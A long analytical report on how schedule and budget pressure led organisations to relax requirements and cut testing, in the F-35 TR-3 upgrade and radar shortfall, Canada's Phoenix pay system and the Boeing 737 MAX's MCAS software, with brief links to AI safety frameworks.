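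In July 2024 the programme office agreed to accept the aircraft provisionally, with some combat functions disabled to make the software more stable. Officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft at Lockheed's sites was too risky. The services could then use the aircraft for training while Lockheed continued to work on the software. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who then ran the programme, considered the software stable enough for safe flight and exercises, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*.

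Early in 2025 Schmidt said the programme was working to restore combat capability that year, but by September officials expected it in 2026. By the end of that month, testers had completed no dedicated operational testing of the 158 TR-3 aircraft that DOT&E found unfit for combat, and the programme office itself had judged the first two versions of their software unsuitable for it.

The upgrade also delayed software for older F-35s. By 2025 the programme had converted most of its developmental test aircraft to TR-3, which left few to test software for the existing fleet. The last planned version of that software needed at least 13 iterations instead of three. It first flew in December 2021 and had still not reached ordinary squadrons by the end of September 2025.

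The government kept some financial leverage over Lockheed by withholding about $5 million for each aircraft it accepted without combat capability. It would release part of the money when Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 such aircraft, probably including some for other countries, so the total withheld would be around $870 million. That is only about 5% of the price of the aircraft, which cost roughly $100 million each.

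When it became clear that Lockheed would not earn most of its fees for on-time delivery, officials redirected more than $200 million of that money to the company for software laboratories, test equipment and repairs to the new hardware. These investments addressed real causes of the delay, but they weakened another incentive, because Lockheed lost less by being late.

### Aircraft without radars

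On 23 June 2026 Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, Schmidt's successor, told a Senate hearing that the Marine Corps had accepted six F-35Bs without radars (Wolfe 2026, *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*). Northrop Grumman, which makes the new AN/APG-85 radar, was late delivering it. The War Zone's *It’s Official* puts delivery of the radar's first production batch in 2028.

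The services could not install the older radar instead because the new one needs a different bulkhead, the internal wall that holds the radar, and the older model does not fit it. Lockheed therefore put ballast in the nose to keep the aircraft balanced. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in March that the Air Force and Navy also expected to take aircraft without radars later in the year.

F-35s without radars can fly and do some training, but are of limited use for combat or combat training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Prepares to Accept F-35s Without Radars*. In an emergency, a pilot might be able to use radar data sent from another F-35, but the aircraft would then depend on that companion and still lack the other functions that rely on its own radar.

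Responsibility is harder to assign here than with TR-3. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. services prepare to receive F-35 jets without radars* explains that the government buys the radar separately and supplies it to Lockheed. Lockheed can therefore finish its own work and still deliver an aircraft that cannot fight.

Masiello said the Marine Corps took the aircraft to avoid blocking the production line and would receive the radars later, according to Sözcü's *Sipariş ettikleri F-35'lerin parçası eksik geldi*. The Turkish newspaper adds that the Pentagon defends running development and production together as a deliberate risk, taken to field advanced technology sooner. Jalopnik's *I Hope F-35s Don't Need Radar, Because They're Being Delivered Without Any* describes two problems with halting production for two years. Skilled workers would look for other jobs, and the United States and its allies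 have a large backlog of orders.

This defence explains why the services accepted the aircraft better than it explains why the programme had no alternative radar. Once Lockheed began building noses that fit only the new radar, any delay at Northrop Grumman would leave finished aircraft without a radar. Building the old nose for longer would have avoided this, but those aircraft might then have needed expensive structural work to take the new radar.

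### From overlap to lower requirements

The programme's decisions combine concurrency and requirement relaxation, and the two are easy to confuse because one often led to the other.

| Decision | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Starting production with under 1% of flight tests complete | Concurrency |
| Moving early ground-attack functions to a later software block to keep the schedule | Requirement relaxation |
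| Building TR-3 aircraft before their computers and software worked | Concurrency |
| Accepting those aircraft with combat functions disabled | Requirement relaxation |
| Building noses that fit only an unfinished radar | Concurrency |
| Accepting those aircraft with ballast instead of a radar | Requirement relaxation |
| Reducing Block 4 to what the programme can deliver by 2031 | Requirement relaxation |

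With both TR-3 and the radar, the factory produced aircraft that could not meet the normal standard for acceptance. Officials could store them, stop the line or lower the standard. Storage and idle workers have obvious, immediate costs, while the harm from an aircraft that cannot fight depends on whether a war comes before it is repaired. Officials therefore have a strong reason to lower the standard, even if they did not plan to at the start.

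The reduction of Block 4 is easier to defend, because the services can plan around a smaller promise that the programme is likely to keep. The programme originally promised 66 new capabilities by 2026 and later added more. It now plans to deliver a smaller set by 2031 and to postpone or drop the rest. Officials chose what to keep based on how mature the technology was, how much money they had and what the services most needed. They acknowledge that the result falls short of the original intent.

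### The effect on readiness

The F-35 fleet became less ready for combat as it grew. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the mission capable rate, the share of time that aircraft in units' possession can fly and perform at least one of their missions, fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time that they can perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%.

Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop in the mission capable rate partly to accepting new aircraft that were not mission capable because of late software. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion work. The new aircraft made up about a fifth of the US fleet at the end of September 2025. If none of them ever counted as mission capable, the rest of the fleet must have averaged about 55% to produce an overall rate of 44%. By this rough calculation, the new aircraft account for at most about half of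 the decline since 2021.

Concurrency may have contributed to the other half less directly. In 2024 the programme office reviewed its maintenance strategy and concluded that, early on, the programme and the services had prioritised buying aircraft over building up repair depots. Continuous development had also left several configurations in service, each with its own maintenance practices and parts. The office now wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031 to improve readiness.

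The office disagrees with how GAO assesses readiness, according to An Ninh Thủ Đô's *Không quân Mỹ nhận loạt tiêm kích tàng hình F-35…không có radar*. Its own figures are higher, but Senator Mark Kelly said at the June hearing that even the programme's optimistic estimates showed only about half the aircraft fully ready, according to UNIAN's *Морська піхота США отримала "сліпі" винищувачі F-35*.

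### The combat record of earlier versions

The best argument for the programme is that older F-35s have done well in war. The United States used them against Venezuela and Iran in 2026, including in attacks on air defences. In the Iran campaign an Israeli F-35 shot down an Iranian Yak-130 jet, and an American F-35 landed safely after an Iranian missile hit it. The Aviationist reported in late March that no enemy had yet destroyed an F-35 in combat. It also noted that the TR-3 problems did not affect over 650 American F-35s, so more than 300 would be available even with half of them out of service.

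The services therefore eventually got a useful aircraft, and early production helped them to have hundreds by 2026. But they may not have needed to start buying in 2007. These campaigns came almost two decades later, and if the programme had tested for a few more years before expanding production, it might still have had a large fleet by then, with fewer aircraft to repair. The Aviationist cautions against drawing firm conclusions from the Iran campaign without figures for sorties, aborted missions and maintenance hours, which would show how much effort it took to keep the aircraft flying.

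## Canada's Phoenix pay system and the functions cut to meet a date

F-35 officials mostly relaxed requirements late, after the factory had built aircraft that could not meet them. The executives behind Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, began cutting requirements almost four years before launch. They removed or deferred more than 100 functions to stay within budget, and later dropped tests to keep the launch date. Phoenix went live in 2016 and failed to pay tens of thousands of people correctly and on time.

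The government began the Phoenix project in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the budget was 310 million Canadian dollars, including $155 million for the software. The government also planned to move pay for 46 of its 101 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where 550 staff would replace about 1,200 pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The smaller staff would provide most of the expected savings of $70 million a year. In 2011 the department in charge, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, hired IBM to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial package.

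The old system needed replacing. In its risk profile, the department described it as "close to imminent collapse", according to Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent review the government commissioned after the launch. But federal pay was unusually hard to automate because about 80 collective agreements contained more than 80,000 rules.

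### Fitting the system to the budget

In spring 2012, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce. This was $119 million more than the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that controls spending, had approved in 2009. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, the executives worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed some pay functions, decided not to test others, assigned fewer people to the work, and cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

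The executives removed or deferred functions that included processing retroactive pay, such as money owed to someone who had temporarily filled a superior's job. Phoenix would also not calculate some kinds of pay automatically, or email people when a pay request needed their attention. The executives planned to add the important functions after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix.

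Removing functions to meet the date could look like iterative development, since pay advisers could do some of the missing steps by hand until the functions were added. The government was also cutting spending at the time. Department officials told Goss Gilroy that they did not think they could get more time or money, so they never formally asked. Other projects asked the Treasury Board for more money in the same period and received it.

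Retroactive pay made up much of the normal workload. Goss Gilroy found that over half of the government's pay transactions had effective dates at least 60 days in the past, because managers were used to doing the paperwork afterwards. PeopleSoft works best when staff enter changes in advance. The department had told other departments this, but the people Goss Gilroy consulted in those departments did not realise that late paperwork would make pay less accurate.

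The executives did not re-examine the expected benefits after cutting the functions that were supposed to produce them. In a 2012 update, the department lowered its estimate of the savings it would make by having employees and managers enter their own data from $46.9 million a year to $17.6 million. But it raised the estimate for efficiencies at the pay centre from $13.7 million to $35.3 million, and the total fell by only $1 million. The plan now depended even more on pay advisers becoming much faster, although the software would do less for them.

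### The advisers leave first

In October 2014, over 700 pay advisers received notice that their jobs would end on 1 April 2016. Many took other jobs before then, which left departments short of advisers and added to the backlog transferred to Miramichi.

The executives had expected few advisers to move to Miramichi. Rosanna Di Paola, one of the executives, told MPs that the department had therefore set up a lengthy training programme, according to openparliament.ca. But Goss Gilroy heard that learning federal pay can take several years. By July 2015 the department knew that the new centre's advisers were slower than the ones they had replaced. The table multiplies the auditors' figures for files per adviser by the centre's 460 advisers.

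| | Pay files per adviser | Files 460 advisers could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Average before centralisation | 184 | about 85,000 |
| Expected at Miramichi before Phoenix | 200 | 92,000 |
| Actual at Miramichi, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

The centre already had 92,000 files, 23,000 more than it could handle. The executives transferred the other 92,000 files without hiring more advisers. At 150 files per adviser, the full load would have required about 1,230 advisers, close to the number of positions the government was eliminating.

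The job notices also made the launch date harder to move. Cancelling or delaying them would have breached the terms the government had negotiated with the unions, unless the most senior officials approved an exception.

### Cancelling the pilot

The department had planned to pilot Phoenix at Natural Resources Canada alone while the old system continued to pay people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. They did not assess the consequences of cancelling it.

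Postponing the Phoenix pilot was reasonable, because the software barely ran and a pilot would have told the executives little. But the defects that prevented the pilot were also strong evidence that the launch date was too early. The executives kept the date and gave up their only chance to try a final version before people relied on it.

The department had identified 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed 111 of them and found that the executives had removed or deferred 30. Of the other 81, 20% failed their tests and the department did not retest them, so at most about 65 of the 111 functions were both present and known to work. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole system, and pay advisers did not complete their final tests.

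A month before launch, an internal list still showed 69 defects, 19 of them major. As a temporary solution, pay advisers were to work around most of them by hand.

### What the executives heard and what they reported

Two outside firms reviewed Phoenix in the weeks before launch. One of them, S.i. Systems, which the department hired, concluded that Phoenix was ready despite finding security risks and a lack of detailed, tested contingency plans. The executives had helped write the firm's interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

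The Treasury Board's secretariat hired the other firm, Gartner, because departments were worried. Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time, since testing was incomplete and defects might remain at launch. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, and running the old system in parallel. In a parallel run, staff process the same data in both systems and compare the results to find errors before anyone is paid incorrectly. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch.

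Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, also raised concerns about testing, training and the pay centre. On 29 January 2016 the department told a meeting of more than 30 senior officials that it had either solved these problems or had procedures to deal with them. It acknowledged more than 100 defects, but said manual solutions were in place. It also warned that it lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running longer. By then this shortage was largely real, but mainly because of the department's own earlier decisions.

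On 18 February the executives told their deputy minister, the civil servant who heads the department, that everything was ready. Their briefing documents mentioned none of the serious problems they knew about. The deputy minister had no independent source of information, since the executives or their subordinates chaired almost all of the project's committees and the department's internal auditors had never audited Phoenix. According to openparliament.ca, Auditor General Michael Ferguson later told MPs that the deputy minister had been in the job for only about a year. Ferguson's staff could not find a document recording who had decided that Phoenix was ready. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April.

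The executives may not have meant to deceive anyone. The auditors doubted that the executives fully understood how bad the problems were. People who watched the briefings told Goss Gilroy they could not tell whether the executives were unaware of the problems, unwilling to admit them, or hoping to fix them before the next briefing. The department had a culture of passing on good news and hiding bad news, and staff who raised concerns said managers dismissed those concerns. According to openparliament.ca, the department told MPs in 2018 that nobody had acted with ill intent, but that two senior executives had misjudged the project's complexity, the warnings and the combined effect of their decisions. Neither received performance pay for 2015–16.

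Officials still give a similar explanation. The Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) attributes Phoenix's failure to underestimating how hard it would be to replace the software and reorganise the pay service at the same time.

IBM says it did what its contract required. Regan Watts of IBM said in 2018 that the software was working as designed, and that training and business processes were the government's responsibility, according to ITPro's *Phoenix Pay*. Some of the record supports IBM. The company had given the government a much higher estimate in 2012, and Goss Gilroy found that it was not free to question the project's basic assumptions. The government also made more than 2,500 changes to the tasks in the contract. MP Kelly McCauley said IBM had told the Senate that it delayed an earlier stage because the system was not ready, according to openparliament.ca.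 But IBM helped the executives decide what to cut.

### How the cuts combined

Each cut increased the need for something that another cut removed. Without automatic calculation of some kinds of pay, advisers had to do more by hand, but there were fewer advisers and many were new. Without email reminders, managers were probably more likely to approve pay changes late. Late approvals became retroactive transactions, which Phoenix handled badly, and this added to the manual work.

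Executives could defend each manual workaround, because an experienced pay adviser with enough time could often make it work. But nobody measured how long all the workarounds would take together, and Goss Gilroy heard that the department had barely involved pay advisers in testing their combined effect.

The executives also gave up the tests most likely to reveal these problems. A pilot or a full trial with ordinary staff would have shown advisers falling behind, and a parallel run would have shown people getting the wrong pay. After the launch, the government had no easy way to return to the old pay system. The department had finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and in all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

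The Australian state of Queensland had made some of the same mistakes in 2010, when its health department introduced a payroll system for about 78,000 employees. Michael Walsh, who led the recovery, described the case to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance (2018). Queensland also launched without a pilot, a parallel run or a way to return to the old system. But it had added about 100 payroll staff before the launch, and then increased the total from 650 to 900. Its errors had stopped growing after four months, while Phoenix's were still growing more than a year after launch. Queensland's system was much smaller and simpler, so staffing may explain only part of the difference. Walsh was not aware of anyone from the Canadian government ever asking him or his organisation for advice.

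### Meeting requirements without paying people correctly

When the executives removed retroactive pay from the launch requirements, testers no longer had to check it, and its absence no longer counted as a failure. This made it easier for the software to pass testing but did not reduce the number of people owed retroactive pay.

Brigitte Fortin, an assistant deputy minister, told MPs that testers had covered the 80,000 pay rules in 16,000 scenarios and that the testing was adequate by IBM's standards, according to openparliament.ca. Goss Gilroy confirmed that the department ran over 16,000 test scripts, which showed that Phoenix could process most transactions, either automatically or with workarounds. This helps explain how officials could sincerely defend the testing. But the scripts did not show what would happen when data arrived late, one employee had several problems at once, or a busy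 adviser had to follow a complicated workaround. Six departments took part in another 207 tests, which usually left out the most complex kinds of pay.

Phoenix did not fully meet even the shorter list of functions, since it failed some tests that nobody repeated. Passing every test would still not have shown that the government could pay its employees correctly, because that depended on people as well as software, and the department never tested the two together.

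In its February 2016 progress summaries, the department rated departments as ready, although their own checklists showed a risk that hundreds of employees would get the wrong pay or none at all. Officials could not explain to the auditors how they had calculated some of the ratings.

### The harm and the cost

In April 2016, 30% of employees had errors in their pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017, the government had more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments to settle because of the errors, and more than 494,500 pay requests were waiting.

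Some people are still dealing with the consequences. Karine Chawla, who works for Transport Canada, took unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill relative and returned around the time Phoenix launched. The government says she owes $35,000 for overpayments dating back to 2017, including money she says she has already repaid, according to Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*.

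Castanet puts the cost of launching and fixing Phoenix at about $5 billion, or roughly 70 years of the savings it was supposed to produce. That is also about 42 times the $119 million gap between IBM's estimate and the approved budget. Spending the extra $119 million in 2012 might not have prevented the failure, since the estimate could have been too low and the government might still have dismissed its pay advisers too early. But even a small chance of avoiding a loss this large would have justified asking for the money.

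At the end of September 2025, the backlog held 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*. Two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. By late January 2026 the backlog was almost the same size, but the share of transactions over a year old had fallen to 45%.

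The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion, not counting what departments will spend on the move. The auditors found that officials were managing the project well so far, but the government has been slow to simplify its pay rules and is customising Dayforce to handle them. In January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid running two systems for so long. All departments should now move by March 2031, according to The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026). That leaves less time to clear the backlog, and any remaining errors could carry over into Dayforce.

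### Telling a smaller scope from a relaxed requirement

Projects often have good reasons to drop functions, and few would finish if they never reduced their scope. The Phoenix case suggests judging a cut by who decides on it, what evidence they use, and whether they tell the users.

Whoever makes the decision should be accountable for the result as well as the cost and date. The Phoenix executives concentrated on budget and schedule, and did not tell the Treasury Board that they had removed functions needed for the promised savings. The heads of other departments were responsible for paying their own staff but had no role in governing the project. Such accountability is especially hard to achieve when an organisation sets its own requirements, as AI developers do when they write and revise their safety frameworks.

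The evidence should show that the remaining system can do the job and that plans that relied on the missing function still work without it. For Phoenix, some of this evidence would have been easy to collect. The department could have given a few advisers a month of real cases, had them use the proposed workarounds, and timed them. It could then have checked whether an adviser working at that pace could handle the expected 400 files.

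Users need to know which functions are missing early enough to prepare, as the US services did with the truncated F-35 software. Canadian departments never received a complete list of Phoenix's functions. Goss Gilroy found no evidence that the department had told users they would have to rely more on pay advisers because less of the work would be automated.

A cut can meet all three conditions and still turn out badly. If the Treasury Board had known everything in 2012, it might have approved the same cuts to save $119 million. But departments would then have had good reason to keep their pay advisers until the missing functions were added.

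## The Boeing 737 MAX and a late change to its flight software

Boeing was under pressure from a rival manufacturer, whereas the Phoenix executives were working to a budget and a date set within their own government. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017, and within two years two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had greatly increased the software's power a year before the aircraft was certified.

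Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgments are those of one party, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

### A rival's aircraft and a promise about training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was leaning towards designing a new small aircraft for the end of the decade, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched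 a version of the 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

Keeping the old design also let Boeing promise airlines cheap training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, sets five levels of training for pilots moving to a new version of an aircraft they already fly. Level B can be a computer course, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to need no more than Level B.

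In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's firm orders and options later reached 391 aircraft, so Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million. The discount was only about 7% to 8% of the $12 million to $15 million that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated Boeing was making on each MAX. But Boeing had also told other airlines that the transition to the MAX would be easy, and in July 2014 it announced that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not give its provisional approval until two years later.

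Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B training "was a design objective", so it was a constraint on the aircraft as well as a sales promise. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that pilots and systems can compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the addition might have led to simulator training.

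### How MCAS grew

The MAX's larger engines would not fit under the 737's low wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

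The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It worked only at high speed, above a set angle of attack and g-force, which airline passengers would rarely experience. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

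The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. If the one in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilot had corrected it.

Boeing already had a more cautious design for MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. MAX pilots had to recognise the problem and follow a procedure that cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

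### The safety assessment that Boeing did not redo

Making a function more powerful also makes its failures more dangerous, so engineers should reassess them. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had not re-evaluated its single- and multiple-failure assessments of MCAS after the 2016 redesign.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, examined the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some supporting documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to cover the low-speed version.

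Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in certification flights. The committee acknowledged that some communications with the FAA mentioned the change. These accounts are compatible with the reviewers' findings, because FAA staff could have watched MCAS work correctly without learning what happens when its sensor fails.

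In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. Another engineer wrote that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue.

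Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that the possibility of faulty data did not justify a redesign, and that the small changes they agreed on needed no more flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that the experts involved had judged that crews could handle the failure with well-understood techniques. Teal said that when he approved the larger MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

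### Four seconds to react

Boeing's case for using one sensor depended on how quickly pilots would react. Engineers classify a failure by its likely consequences, and a sufficiently dangerous one requires a backup, such as a second sensor. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. It therefore did not rate the failure as serious enough to need a backup.

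In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight software and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the result, although no rule required it to do so.

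A single slow reaction does not show that most pilots would fail, but even a small share of slow reactions is too many if they lead to a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor fails in the dangerous way once in 100,000 flights and one crew in ten responds too slowly. That would mean one crash per million flights. If a flight counts as one mission, this rate is ten times the upper end of the usual target for life-critical systems.

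Airline pilots also faced a harder problem than the test pilot. A failed sensor set off several other warnings, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also caused false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how all of this together would affect pilots. The international reviewers could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

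The day before the first crash, the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault. An extra pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had used them. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Within hours of the redesign's approval in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the FAA for permission to remove it. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, later said the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft instead of educating them on details of the system.

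### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

The FAA authorises some company employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing these "authorised representatives" remained on the company's payroll but were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Delegation has practical advantages, since company engineers know the design well and the FAA has limited staff. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international reviewers found too few FAA specialists on the MAX and those assigned knew too little about MCAS. Delegating more work could ease the shortage, but it also left the FAA with less direct knowledge of the aircraft.

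The FAA initially kept control of the stabiliser safety assessment, which covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's submission and delegated the approval. In January 2017 it rejected another MCAS-related assessment because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The international reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have required one on MCAS if its technical staff had fully understood the system. They thought that writing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

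The committee documented four cases on the MAX in which authorised representatives did not pass important information to the FAA. At least four representatives, for example, knew about the 10-second test. Not all of these omissions broke the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These percentages do not show whether any of the pressure concerned MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international reviewers also cited such pressure on Boeing's certification staff.

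In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) interpret the case as normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What the pressure can explain

The committee found plenty of evidence of cost and schedule pressure, but much of it has no documented connection to the mistakes with MCAS.

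| Evidence of pressure | Connection to MCAS |
|---|---|
| A countdown clock in the managers' conference room, marking power-on and first flight | None documented, and both milestones came before the redesign |
| A cut of 2,000 work hours in avionics regression testing in 2012 | None documented |
| Stock options for Teal after the first flight, to thank him for keeping to schedule | He approved the redesign, but no record shows that the reward influenced him |
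| A factory supervisor's warnings in 2018 that production pressure was harming quality | None documented, and Boeing had already finished the design |
| A 2013 plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system | Direct, because the meeting notes give the reason |

The 2013 plan is the strongest evidence. Boeing employees wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed. The notes show that the employees wanted to avoid extra scrutiny and training, although no senior officials attended the meeting and the description was technically accurate. Boeing also points out that the team decided to keep the name. The Transportation Department's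 inspector general found that, because of how Boeing had presented MCAS, the FAA did not focus on it.

The evidence that schedule pressure led to the single sensor and the missing reassessment is weaker. In the documents the committee describes, no one says that a second sensor would take too long, or skips the reassessment to meet a date. The engineers may simply have trusted their assumption about pilots. Schedule pressure could have made them less willing to question it, but this is an inference.

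Boeing could also have afforded more testing, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry and made its promise about training, but not why it didn't have MCAS use a second sensor that was already on the aircraft.

### Flying on while Boeing prepared a fix

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Between the crashes, airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software.

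There were reasons not to ground the 737 MAX immediately after the Lion Air crash. One crash is limited evidence against a design, and the European Union had banned Lion Air from its airports between 2007 and 2016. A mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor, a refurbished part, a day before the crash. The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

In early November Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. Neither named MCAS, although the FAA had included it in a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked.

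In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The fleet was still small, so the implied risk over the few months a fix was expected to take was much lower. The accident record suggested a higher risk. The MAX had crashed once in its first 17 months of service, and at that rate the chance of at least one more crash in the next four and a half months was about 23%. This crude estimate rests on a single event and is probably too high, because nobody would have made it without a crash, but it also ignores the growth of the fleet, which would raise it.

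The FAA could reasonably let the aircraft fly only if the instructions would protect passengers in the meantime. But the instructions depended on pilots recognising the fault and responding quickly, and the Lion Air crash had just cast doubt on whether pilots would do so. The FAA also learned in December that Boeing had not redone its failure assessments or tested the combined warnings in a simulator, but it did not find that either omission broke FAA rules.

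The fix was also slow. Airlines can load new software onto a whole fleet fairly quickly, but engineers must first work out what it should do, test it and get it approved. Boeing and the FAA still disagreed about training. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about the revised MCAS, and on 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

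The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after other authorities had done so. Early predictions of a quick software fix proved wrong, and the aircraft was still grounded 18 months later as investigators and engineers kept finding new safety problems.

Boeing had also postponed an earlier software fix. In August 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, when it launched another version of the MAX, and did not tell airlines or the FAA about the problem until after the Lion Air crash. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, and the FAA said its safety rules did not require one. But the approved design included it, and Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described it as working. Boeing probably found the delay easier to accept because it knew it could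 update the software later.

### Compliance and reform

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. A draft FAA review from February 2019, after the first crash, reached the same conclusion but questioned some assumptions, including those about pilots' reaction times. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw the crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulations were flawed. This argument is persuasive, but it does not excuse Boeing, which had itself required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive. MCAS interfered with recovery in both crashes.

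Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 the company recommended simulator training, abandoning the promise that pilots wouldn't need it, which had shaped the aircraft's design. By then Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Simulator training alone might not have prevented the crashes, because the instructors would also have needed to know about MCAS.

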